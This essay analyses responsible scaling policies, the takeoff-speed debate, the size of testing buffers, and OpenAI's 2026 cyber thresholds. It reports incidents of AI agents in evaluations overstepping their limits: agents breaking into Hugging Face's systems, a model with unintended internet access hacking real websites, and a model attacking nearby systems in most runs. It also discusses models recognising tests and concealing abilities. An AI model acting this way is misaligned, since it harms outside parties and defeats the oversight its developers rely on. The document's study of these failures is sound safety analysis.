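Christiano was involved in both the takeoff debate and the development of RSPs. METR credited him with "much of the intellectual content and design" of RSPs, and thanked Karnofsky and Painter for help with framing and language. In an October 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described Christiano as leading the push for AI companies to adopt such policies. Christiano was also a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board.

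The ideas are linked too, because an RSP is recognisably a plan for a slow takeoff. More than a year before the first RSP, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* described how people in a slow takeoff could test AI systems slightly below human level, see how those systems responded and get governments involved, without having to get everything right ahead of time. In a fast takeoff, they would have to prepare everything blindly.

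Christiano's October 2023 post makes a similar assumption, since it expects clear warning signs. He put the chance at well over 90 percent that Anthropic's threshold for its next level of safeguards would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe. One commenter who had helped draft the testing method broadly agreed, but said it mattered that testers had to count a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10 percent of the time, and had to spend about $1,000 of computation on each task.

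### The dispute over a tenfold reduction

Christiano estimated that very good RSPs might cut risk tenfold. Another commenter called this estimate "wild" and thought the outcome depended mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. The commenter argued that even if the tests worked almost perfectly, RSPs would probably lead to a pause of a few years, which was unlikely to make the difference between failure and success.

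Christiano replied that he was assuming international regulation, not just voluntary promises, and that a very good RSP would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. If governments had halted a $10 trillion industry over safety, he expected the effort on the problem to be perhaps a thousand times greater than in a low-effort world. Even if researchers still failed, he gave the world perhaps a 50 percent chance of continuing the pause for many years, long enough for other technologies or institutions to change the situation.

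The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would have only about a 5 percent chance of changing the outcome, and later raised this to about 20 percent. The commenter also came to accept that national and international policies can have large effects, but still estimated a risk reduction of about 1.25-fold. Neither side had much evidence about how the difficulty of alignment is distributed, which was the question that divided them most.

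A simple calculation shows where forecasts of takeoff come into this. Let *s* be the share of the original risk that comes without usable warning, and let *f* be the fraction of the other risk that remains after people have responded to the warnings. Then

remaining risk = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

A tenfold reduction leaves at most a tenth of the original risk. So even if people respond perfectly (*f* = 0), no more than a tenth of the risk can come without warning. If a twentieth comes without warning, the response has to remove about 95 percent of the rest.

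Christiano and the commenter were arguing mainly about *f*. The commenter was willing to assume nearly perfect tests, and Christiano said he worried most about whether people would manage risks they had already detected. Someone who agreed with all of Christiano's 2018 essay could still side with the commenter.

But the tenfold figure also requires *s* to be small, which is in tension with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. If fast takeoffs carried a third of the risk and never gave any warning, even a perfect response could reduce the total only threefold. The two estimates are compatible if most takeoffs that are fast by the economic test would still show up in tests of ability. That is plausible, since a test can detect an ability before it affects the economy, but it is a substantial assumption about how AI will progress.

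The tenfold figure also omits some dangers. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere given a 15 percent chance that humanity would go badly wrong in some other way during a period of rapid technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano agreed that an RSP would not address such risks, and thought very few AI policies would.

### How much the shared origins prove

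This history does not establish that RSPs are gradualism turned into policy. Yudkowsky made a broader argument in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, that Open Philanthropy and its allies had badly reasoned beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He invited readers to refute him. If he is right, that would help explain why some ideas attracted money and others did not, but it would not show that any particular idea fails when the beliefs behind it are false.

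Personal connections are also weak evidence of shared forecasts. Davidson thanked Christiano and Karnofsky for feedback on his report, but he thanked Yudkowsky and Soares as well.

Christiano did not treat gradual progress as certain either. He gave fast takeoff a one-in-three chance and told Patel that AI development would be very fast by default. In his October 2023 post, he warned of "some risk of a catastrophe surprisingly soon". He told a commenter that there was a small but real risk even below Anthropic's threshold, and that he would vote for a lower threshold.

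He also suggested that governments might limit how quickly the effective compute of the most advanced models grows, partly to reduce the risk of surprises. This counts against the idea that he simply assumed smooth progress, because such a limit would be unnecessary if progress were bound to be slow. But it also suggests that he saw how much warnings depend on a manageable pace. The limit would be a government rule, separate from the promises in an RSP.

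A better way to test the dependence is to take the case for RSPs apart and ask what each step needs.

| Step in the case for RSPs | What it needs from AI progress |
|---|---|
| Specific public promises let outsiders judge and criticise a developer's plans | Nothing in particular |
| Developers begin urgent work on security and other safeguards | Nothing in particular, if the work starts well before a threshold |
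| Policies improve with practice and make regulation easier | Enough calendar time |
| Tests reveal a dangerous ability before a catastrophe | No jump over the safety buffer |
| Developers put safeguards in place after a warning | Enough calendar time, unless they stop development |
| Experience with weaker models helps make stronger ones safe | Good behaviour that carries over as ability grows |

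Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can therefore support RSPs because they improve security and increase public scrutiny, without accepting Christiano's view of takeoff. But that person has much less reason to believe the promise to stop in time, which is what drew many pessimists to RSPs.

Soares's argument threatens the last step most, but a policy can be written to rely on that step less. METR suggested that for the most extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely until the basic science of AI safety had advanced far enough. A developer that kept this promise would not have to trust that good behaviour in weaker models would carry over to stronger ones, though it would still depend on its tests to know when to pause.

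## Test intervals and safety buffers in Anthropic's first policies

A promise to stop in time fails if a model's dangerous abilities increase by more than the safety buffer between two tests. To guard against this, Anthropic set numerical limits and targets in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, including a limit on how much a model could grow between tests and a target for the size of the buffer. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the company had kept one of its numbers, relaxed another and dropped a third.

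### The numbers in version 1.0

Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It judged the leading models of 2023 to be at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

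Anthropic promised to test for signs of the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also test every three months, because better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can make a finished model more capable. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a test would come out positive at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

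The buffer had to be larger than the interval because serious tests take time and training continues while they run. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and has four times as much effective compute by the next. The danger begins at six times the effective compute of the first test, so compute can grow another 1.5-fold while the second test runs.

How long that lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version of the policy, roughly estimates that the effective compute of leading models grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, sixfold growth takes about six months, and the final stretch from fourfold to sixfold takes about six weeks. Anthropic later aimed to finish a full round of tests in about a month, which would just fit within those six weeks. The tests would no longer fit if effective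 compute grew more than about 130-fold a year, and growth during a single training run can be faster than the yearly average.

Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. With a sixfold interval, a sixfold buffer would leave no time for testing.

Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4, and the tests for it, before it trained any ASL-3 model. It said that defining every level in advance would produce rules that did not stand the test of time. Each of these rules depends on something about how AI progresses:

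| Rule in version 1.0 | What has to be true | By version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test after every fourfold increase in effective compute | No ability goes from below the trigger to dangerous within a fourfold increase | Anthropic kept the figure |
| Test every three months | Better tools, prompts and fine-tuning add little danger in three months | Six months |
| Leave a sixfold buffer | Testers know roughly how much effective compute separates the warning from the danger | Anthropic dropped the figure |
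| Define the next level before training models at the current one | No model skips a level, and people can describe a danger before any model poses it | Anthropic promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards |

### Two jumps

Suppose a hypothetical task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and a model counts as dangerous once it succeeds half the time. To reach that threshold, the model must get each step right about 96.6 percent of the time. If testers expect the error rate per step to halve with every fourfold increase in effective compute, they would need to set the trigger at a success rate of about 18 percent to get a sixfold buffer.

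The table follows a model that was just short of the trigger at its last test. In the middle column, its errors fall as the testers expected. In the last column, they fall to a quarter with each fourfold increase, perhaps because a new training method fixed a weakness that had caused most of them.

| Effective compute since the last test | Success if errors halve | Success if errors fall to a quarter |
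|---|---|---|
| 1× | 18% | 18% |
| 2.45× | 33% | 50% |
| 4× (next test) | 43% | 66% |
| 6× | 50% | 76% |

The expected jump, from 18 to 43 percent between two tests, is large, but the buffer is big enough to cover it. The test comes out positive before the model is dangerous, and the developer can stop. With the faster improvement, the model becomes dangerous well before the next test, at 2.45 times its earlier effective compute instead of the six times the buffer was meant to cover. This happens even though the developer has followed every rule.

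Anthropic had a plan in case a model passed the next level during training. The company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. It would then investigate and change the policy, perhaps by testing more often. This is a sensible response to an accident, provided nobody has stolen or misused the model before the test reveals the problem.

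The scheme's weakness is that Anthropic measured its buffer in effective compute, while the danger depends on what a model can do. To convert one into the other, testers need to know how quickly a particular dangerous skill improves with scale. Yudkowsky had raised this difficulty about smooth trends.

### Do abilities jump?

In 2022 Srivastava and colleagues noticed that language models' scores on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection, rose suddenly as the models grew. Researchers began to call such skills "emergent abilities". A 2023 reply showed that many of the jumps depended on how researchers scored the answers, and that an improvement that looked sudden on one measure could look smooth on another. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) recounts both findings.

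The 20-step task shows how both can be right. Between the two tests in the last column, success at the whole task rises from 18 to 66 percent, while the share of steps the model gets right rises only from about 92 to 98 percent. A tester who tracked single steps would see steady progress and might predict the jump. But someone who wants to do harm needs the whole task to work, so the danger arrives just as abruptly whichever measure testers use. Tracking single steps helps only if testers have found that measure beforehand and know how many steps have to go right.

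Predictions have improved since then, though mostly for harmless abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews attempts to use smaller models to predict sudden gains in larger ones, and concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. One group found that simple proxy tasks, on which small models already make measurable progress, can predict how larger models will do on harder tasks. Its data came from ordinary tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge, most of them in Chinese. It is less clear that anyone could find an equally good proxy for making a weapon, since testers can't check the prediction against the real task.

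*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, reports that by November 2026 researchers could predict a model's overall error in predicting text before training it, but this approach still failed for individual abilities because they can change suddenly. Researchers therefore try to forecast specific behaviours directly. They have defined the problem most explicitly for memorisation, using smaller models and partly trained versions of the target model to predict which passages it will be able to repeat. This is useful progress, but a developer deciding how far to scale needs forecasts of rarer and more complicated skills.

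*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a task for future research: finding the level of text-prediction error at which skills such as strategic planning tend to appear. Developers would then know when in a training run to look for those skills. A buffer based on such a level would have a much better foundation than Anthropic's sixfold figure.

The record gives gradualists some support. Shah and colleagues described two sudden gains, each over a roughly tenfold increase in computation. Anthropic's fourfold interval would have put at least one test inside each increase. However, if the models in a family are ten times apart in computation, nobody can tell how much of that increase the skill needed. It might have appeared within the first doubling.

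Progress between more recent models has been uneven. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview to be worth several ordinary release cycles. An internal successor that Anthropic called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that the index understated Model 2's abilities because Anthropic had built it for internal work. Even so, a developer that tracked only the index would have expected a much smaller gain in the model's ability to stand in for researchers.

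### Why better text prediction is a poor guide

In version 1.0, Anthropic planned to track effective compute through metrics such as loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as training computation grows, which makes it attractive for scheduling tests, but it is much less useful for predicting when a particular danger will arise.

Part of the reason is that loss is an average over an enormous amount of text. Suppose that only one word in 10,000 depends on some specialised skill, and that learning the skill cuts the model's loss on those words from 5 to 1. The average falls by 0.0004. If the average was about 2, that is a drop of 0.02 percent, which is too small to notice on a graph even though the model may have gone from useless to expert at the skill.

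Small gains in accuracy also matter more on longer tasks. A model that gets 95 percent of steps right will finish a 100-step task less than 1 percent of the time, but one that gets 99 percent right will finish more than a third of the time. The same gain would barely change the results of a one-step quiz. Some improvement also comes after a model has learned to predict text, when people give it tools, let it check its own work or train it further on a particular kind of problem.

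Danger may also grow quite steadily if a task needs many skills that improve at different times, or if partial success is useful to an attacker. Loss can fall smoothly whether dangerous abilities appear suddenly or gradually, so a developer can't use that smoothness to decide how large the buffer should be.

### How Anthropic loosened the rules

In October 2024, with version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the three-month testing rule with a six-month one. It had found that testing every three months led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. This was a real drawback, but the longer gap used up much more of the old buffer, because at 35-fold growth a year, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six.

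The fourfold rule might not have caught this. Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold annual growth combines 4.2-fold growth in training computation, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Anthropic had no good measure of the last factor, which is why it set a six-month limit. The other two give about 12-fold growth a year, so they would take between six and seven months to reach fourfold. At the average pace, the six-month limit would therefore come first, and total growth by then would nearly equal the sixfold buffer.

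Anthropic dropped the buffer figure in the same revision, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. This suggests that the original figure of six was largely a guess. But uncertainty about the right size is ordinarily a reason for a larger buffer. Anthropic instead required its staff to make a positive case that each model they tested thoroughly was far enough from every threshold, and to forecast informally how much it might improve before the next round of testing. If they couldn't make the case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

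This was stricter than version 1.0 in one respect, because an ambiguous result now counted against the model. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could respond to a positive test by deciding that the test had been too cautious and writing a new one. The change moved partway toward the burden of proof that pause campaigners wanted, although Anthropic still decided whether its own models had met it.

One critic nevertheless thought version 2.0 was much weaker, because its "if" depended on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders instead of the result of a stated test. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic hadn't fully specified its tests in version 1.0 either, and that the leaders would be approving or rejecting a case their staff had already made. The critic accepted both points but still thought the conditions had become vaguer. That vagueness is a serious loss for anyone worried about sudden jumps,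 because outsiders could work out from four and six how large a jump the first policy would tolerate, but they can't do the same with "sufficiently far".

The revised policy also relied on a preliminary check. A new model needed no thorough testing if it was less than fourfold ahead in effective compute and less than six months of other improvements had accumulated, unless Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. The company planned to measure effective compute on subjects related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, which was better than using text prediction alone. But a model could still improve sharply at one dangerous task while the combined measure changed little.

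In March 2025, less than two months before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped its rule about defining the next safety level. It argued that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list. The new version named some more distant thresholds, including AI that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and allowed for models that would need to skip a level of safeguards. But Anthropic had yet to say what the ASL-4 safeguards for a model that crossed the weapons threshold would involve. If a model had suddenly reached that level, the company would have had to design the safeguards when it already needed them.

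### What tests can miss

Even a well-sized buffer fails if testers underestimate the model. They have to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. Anthropic acknowledged in version 1.0 that nobody could place a true upper limit on what a model can do. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it could answer, and a partly trained model may perform poorly on tests because it has not yet had the fine-tuning that would make its knowledge usable. In later versions, Anthropic promised to test models without their safety training and to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

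Poor elicitation shrinks the buffer. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after training are worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. By that estimate, if testers use methods a year behind an attacker's, a sixfold buffer becomes a twofold one, which is smaller than the fourfold interval between tests. The developer could then miss the danger even if ability grew smoothly.

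Tests also sample far less behaviour than real use does. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, but a billion requests will produce about 1,000 such answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) narrowed this gap by estimating how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, then using the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. The method worked for help with dangerous chemistry and for power-seeking actions. It predicts how one model will behave in wider use, but it can't predict what a larger model will be able to do.

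Models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure their progress. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (Axios, August 2026) quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If every new model passes a test, the test cannot show how much the latest one improved. Developers then need harder tests, which usually take longer to build and run.

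A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In 2023 Anthropic expected this problem at ASL-4, where a misaligned model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August after a third version of the policy had replaced the original design, listed among the limitations of its analysis that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Mowshowitz thought the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, but noted that the evidence came largely from tests that a model with such abilities might recognise. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice every warning sign. In one evaluation, its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only in a later review.

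Anthropic included another limitation in the same list: "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale." Propensities are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. The warning matters because Anthropic relied partly on its experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in its current ones. A large enough buffer could guard against a sudden change in ability, but a buffer of any size could fail if propensities changed suddenly, because it measures only how far a model is from being able to do harm.

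## How much warning the cyberattack thresholds gave in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's models reached two successive cyberattack thresholds in less than seven months. The dates show how much warning there was, which can be compared with how long the company took to put its safeguards in place. Both thresholds belong to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the company's approach draws partly on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies.

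### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI calls the lower threshold High. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a High model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real attacks.

The upper threshold is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

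- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group.

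The development requirement is much harder to meet on time. If a test shows that a model is High, the developer can comply by delaying its release while it works on safeguards. But by the time a test shows that a model is Critical, the developer has already been training and running it. To have the safeguards ready, the developer must start building them before the test, based on a forecast.

### Six months from High to Critical

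The timeline below includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its tests are separate from OpenAI's thresholds but measure much the same abilities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI rates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beats AISI's small test network |
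| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 10–13 November 2026 | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 1 December 2026 | AISI reports that both Astra models beat its hardest network in every completed run |

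OpenAI's High threshold worked much as the designers of such policies would have wanted. In November 2025 the company expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and it later planned as though each new model could reach High. Its three tests covered professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and complete attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

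GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all. It did no better on the puzzles than GPT-5.2-Codex, and its score on web applications rose only from 87 to 90 percent. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was High. It applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out, which amounts to a safety buffer. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

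Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

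OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to solve a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as Kumail Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This suggests that a model can beat a weakly defended network before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, although GPT-5.5 also came with safeguards.

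The next warning came in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where the company said it had concluded the night before, after a few days of testing, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it used several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

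Six months passed between the first High model and the first possibly Critical one, and only four between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's warning about Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days after that warning and released the model two days later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives the same release date.

OpenAI judged its models on these dates, but the abilities may have appeared at other times. If GPT-5.3-Codex had not actually reached High, or Astra had already reached Critical before the August tests, the true gap was shorter than six months.

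### The Zero Energy test

AISI had said in April that networks without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't be used to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to design, build and secure a harder network, called Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of accounts and permissions, for corporate, management and research computers. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

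Each model started with a computer that could reach the network, but with no account on the company's systems. Its goal was to take control of the research computers by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
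| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

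The test matches OpenAI's second condition for Critical quite closely, since the models devised a complete attack on a hardened network from a single goal. AISI said the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. But several features made the attack easier than it might be in practice:

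- AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what members of the public can make them do.
- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the intrusion.
- AISI disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- An error in the router's setup let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

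The lack of active defenders may be the most important of these. An experienced security team might still stop an intruder that Zero Energy's automated defences missed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that its success rate at evading detection was 52 percent, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but does not find that it could successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's assessment disagrees, perhaps partly because "hardened" has no agreed meaning.

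### Whether the safeguards were ready

OpenAI said a Critical model could cause severe harm either because a malicious person used it or because the model took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The warning time was quite different for the two.

OpenAI had useful time to prepare for misuse. It had been strengthening its protections since February, and Astra could do little for outside criminals until the company released it or someone stole the weights. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used filters and monitoring, and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company judged these protections sufficient for release, but the remaining failures matter because an attacker can keep trying.

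Safeguards against unauthorised actions were late. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical and that it was pausing whatever internal work on the model did not yet meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of tasks were still on hold. The company also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools.

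OpenAI had also had a warning from a real intrusion that summer, when AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The intrusion happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so its policy did not yet require Critical-level safeguards during development. This suggests that the threshold for those safeguards was too high.

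OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks because of the incident, while it isolated its research systems and expanded monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) until 28 August. Much of this work began in response to the break-in, so if OpenAI had waited for the test result to start, the safeguards would probably have taken longer than the 25 days between the first Critical warning and the confirmed rating.

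The new measures were substantial, with monitoring alone adding roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covered. OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in, giving models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. This counts somewhat against Soares's fear that greater ability will undo good behaviour. But OpenAI already understood the break-in when it designed the test, so Astra's result is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

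Six months of warning would have been enough to build these safeguards if OpenAI had begun serious work on them when its models first reached High, but the policy did not require it to. The company's willingness to pause made up for some of the delay, but pausing after a test result can't undo whatever a model did before the test.

Defenders outside OpenAI may have only a few more months to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports an AISI estimate that models with publicly available weights trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If that lag holds, a model like GPT-6 Astra will become available between January and April 2027 for anyone to download, and users will be able to remove its safeguards. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in cyber ability.

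### Small steps or a leap?

Much of this record fits the gradualist view. The thresholds came in the expected order, and OpenAI correctly forecast the first and recognised the second before release. Models also improved more steadily at the individual steps of an attack than at completing a whole one. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but full completions rose from none to 3 in 10 attempts.

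Irregular found similarly modest changes in most individual skills. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws. Gains of this size can turn rare success at a long attack into regular success, as in the hypothetical 20-step task.

So the change from never to always on Zero Energy does not prove that the underlying skills jumped. The router error might also have made the change sharper, if Astra detected the error and Sol did not.

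For a capability threshold, however, the critics have the stronger argument. A developer that set its trigger at one success in ten on Zero Energy would have had no earlier warning than one that set it at nine in ten, because no tested model scored in between. A useful trigger would have needed to measure partial progress or use an easier test, and someone would have had to work out beforehand how close that result was to the danger.

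OpenAI's models did not skip a level, but this is also weaker evidence for the gradualist view than it seems. High and Critical are broad categories, so a company that releases models every few months will usually reach them in order even when progress is very fast. People may still have had too little time at each level.

Building new tests also takes time. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Two models passed it on every attempt the first time it was used, so its success rate can no longer show whether a later model is better, although time and cost still can. If AISI began a harder network in December 2026 and needed another five months, it would be ready in May 2027, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's models took less than eight months to get from High to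 Critical.

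## The biological weapons threshold and the optimists' objection

Pessimists worry that dangerous abilities will arrive too suddenly for a capability threshold to catch. Optimists object that people who set such a threshold already assume that a catastrophe nobody has seen is a real prospect, and that the AI model is the right place to prevent it. Biological weapons are a good test of this objection, because in 2025 Anthropic activated its safeguards against them without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold.

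### Two kinds of doubt

Some optimists doubt that the danger is large. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers an AI takeover far-fetched. He has argued that language models lack the planning ability and the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. If he is right, language models will never reach the most alarming thresholds, so a developer that agrees with him gives up little by making an if-then commitment to respond at those thresholds.

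LeCun has also argued that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave research and development alone. This separate claim could be true even if models became extremely capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a detailed case for it in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they think this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk, just as the weapons information already online doesn't make it an internet risk.

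Their reason is that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. Someone who wants to steal passwords from a company's staff might ask a model for a persuasive email. Nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so the model's developer must either block a lot of legitimate writing or let the fraud through. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work better, and they work regardless of who or what wrote the email. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where people buy materials and suppliers screen orders.

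Someone who accepts this argument has little reason to accept Karnofsky's example commitment, even as insurance. The commitment leaves open whether a model will ever be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, but it assumes that the developer should restrict any model that can. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that assumption.

Their argument is weaker for weapons than for email fraud. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says that the experts it consulted expected AI to help mainly with long processes that require repeated exchanges. A long conversation about making a weapon reveals much more about the user's purpose than a request for one email does.

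Existing defences may not be enough even if they work equally well against attackers who use AI, because AI could increase the number of attackers. Suppose that ten groups per decade are capable of making a weapon and that screening stops 95 percent of them, so that one gets through every 20 years on average. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 100 per decade, the same screening lets five through. Screening would have to stop 99.5 percent of them to restore the old level of risk. Restricting the model would also help, because halving the number of capable groups halves the risk however good the screening is.

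In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson took up the dispute in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that attackers can use a new ability at once, without the slow changes in organisations that delay AI's economic effects, but they preferred to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For biological weapons, this would include better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in the defences.

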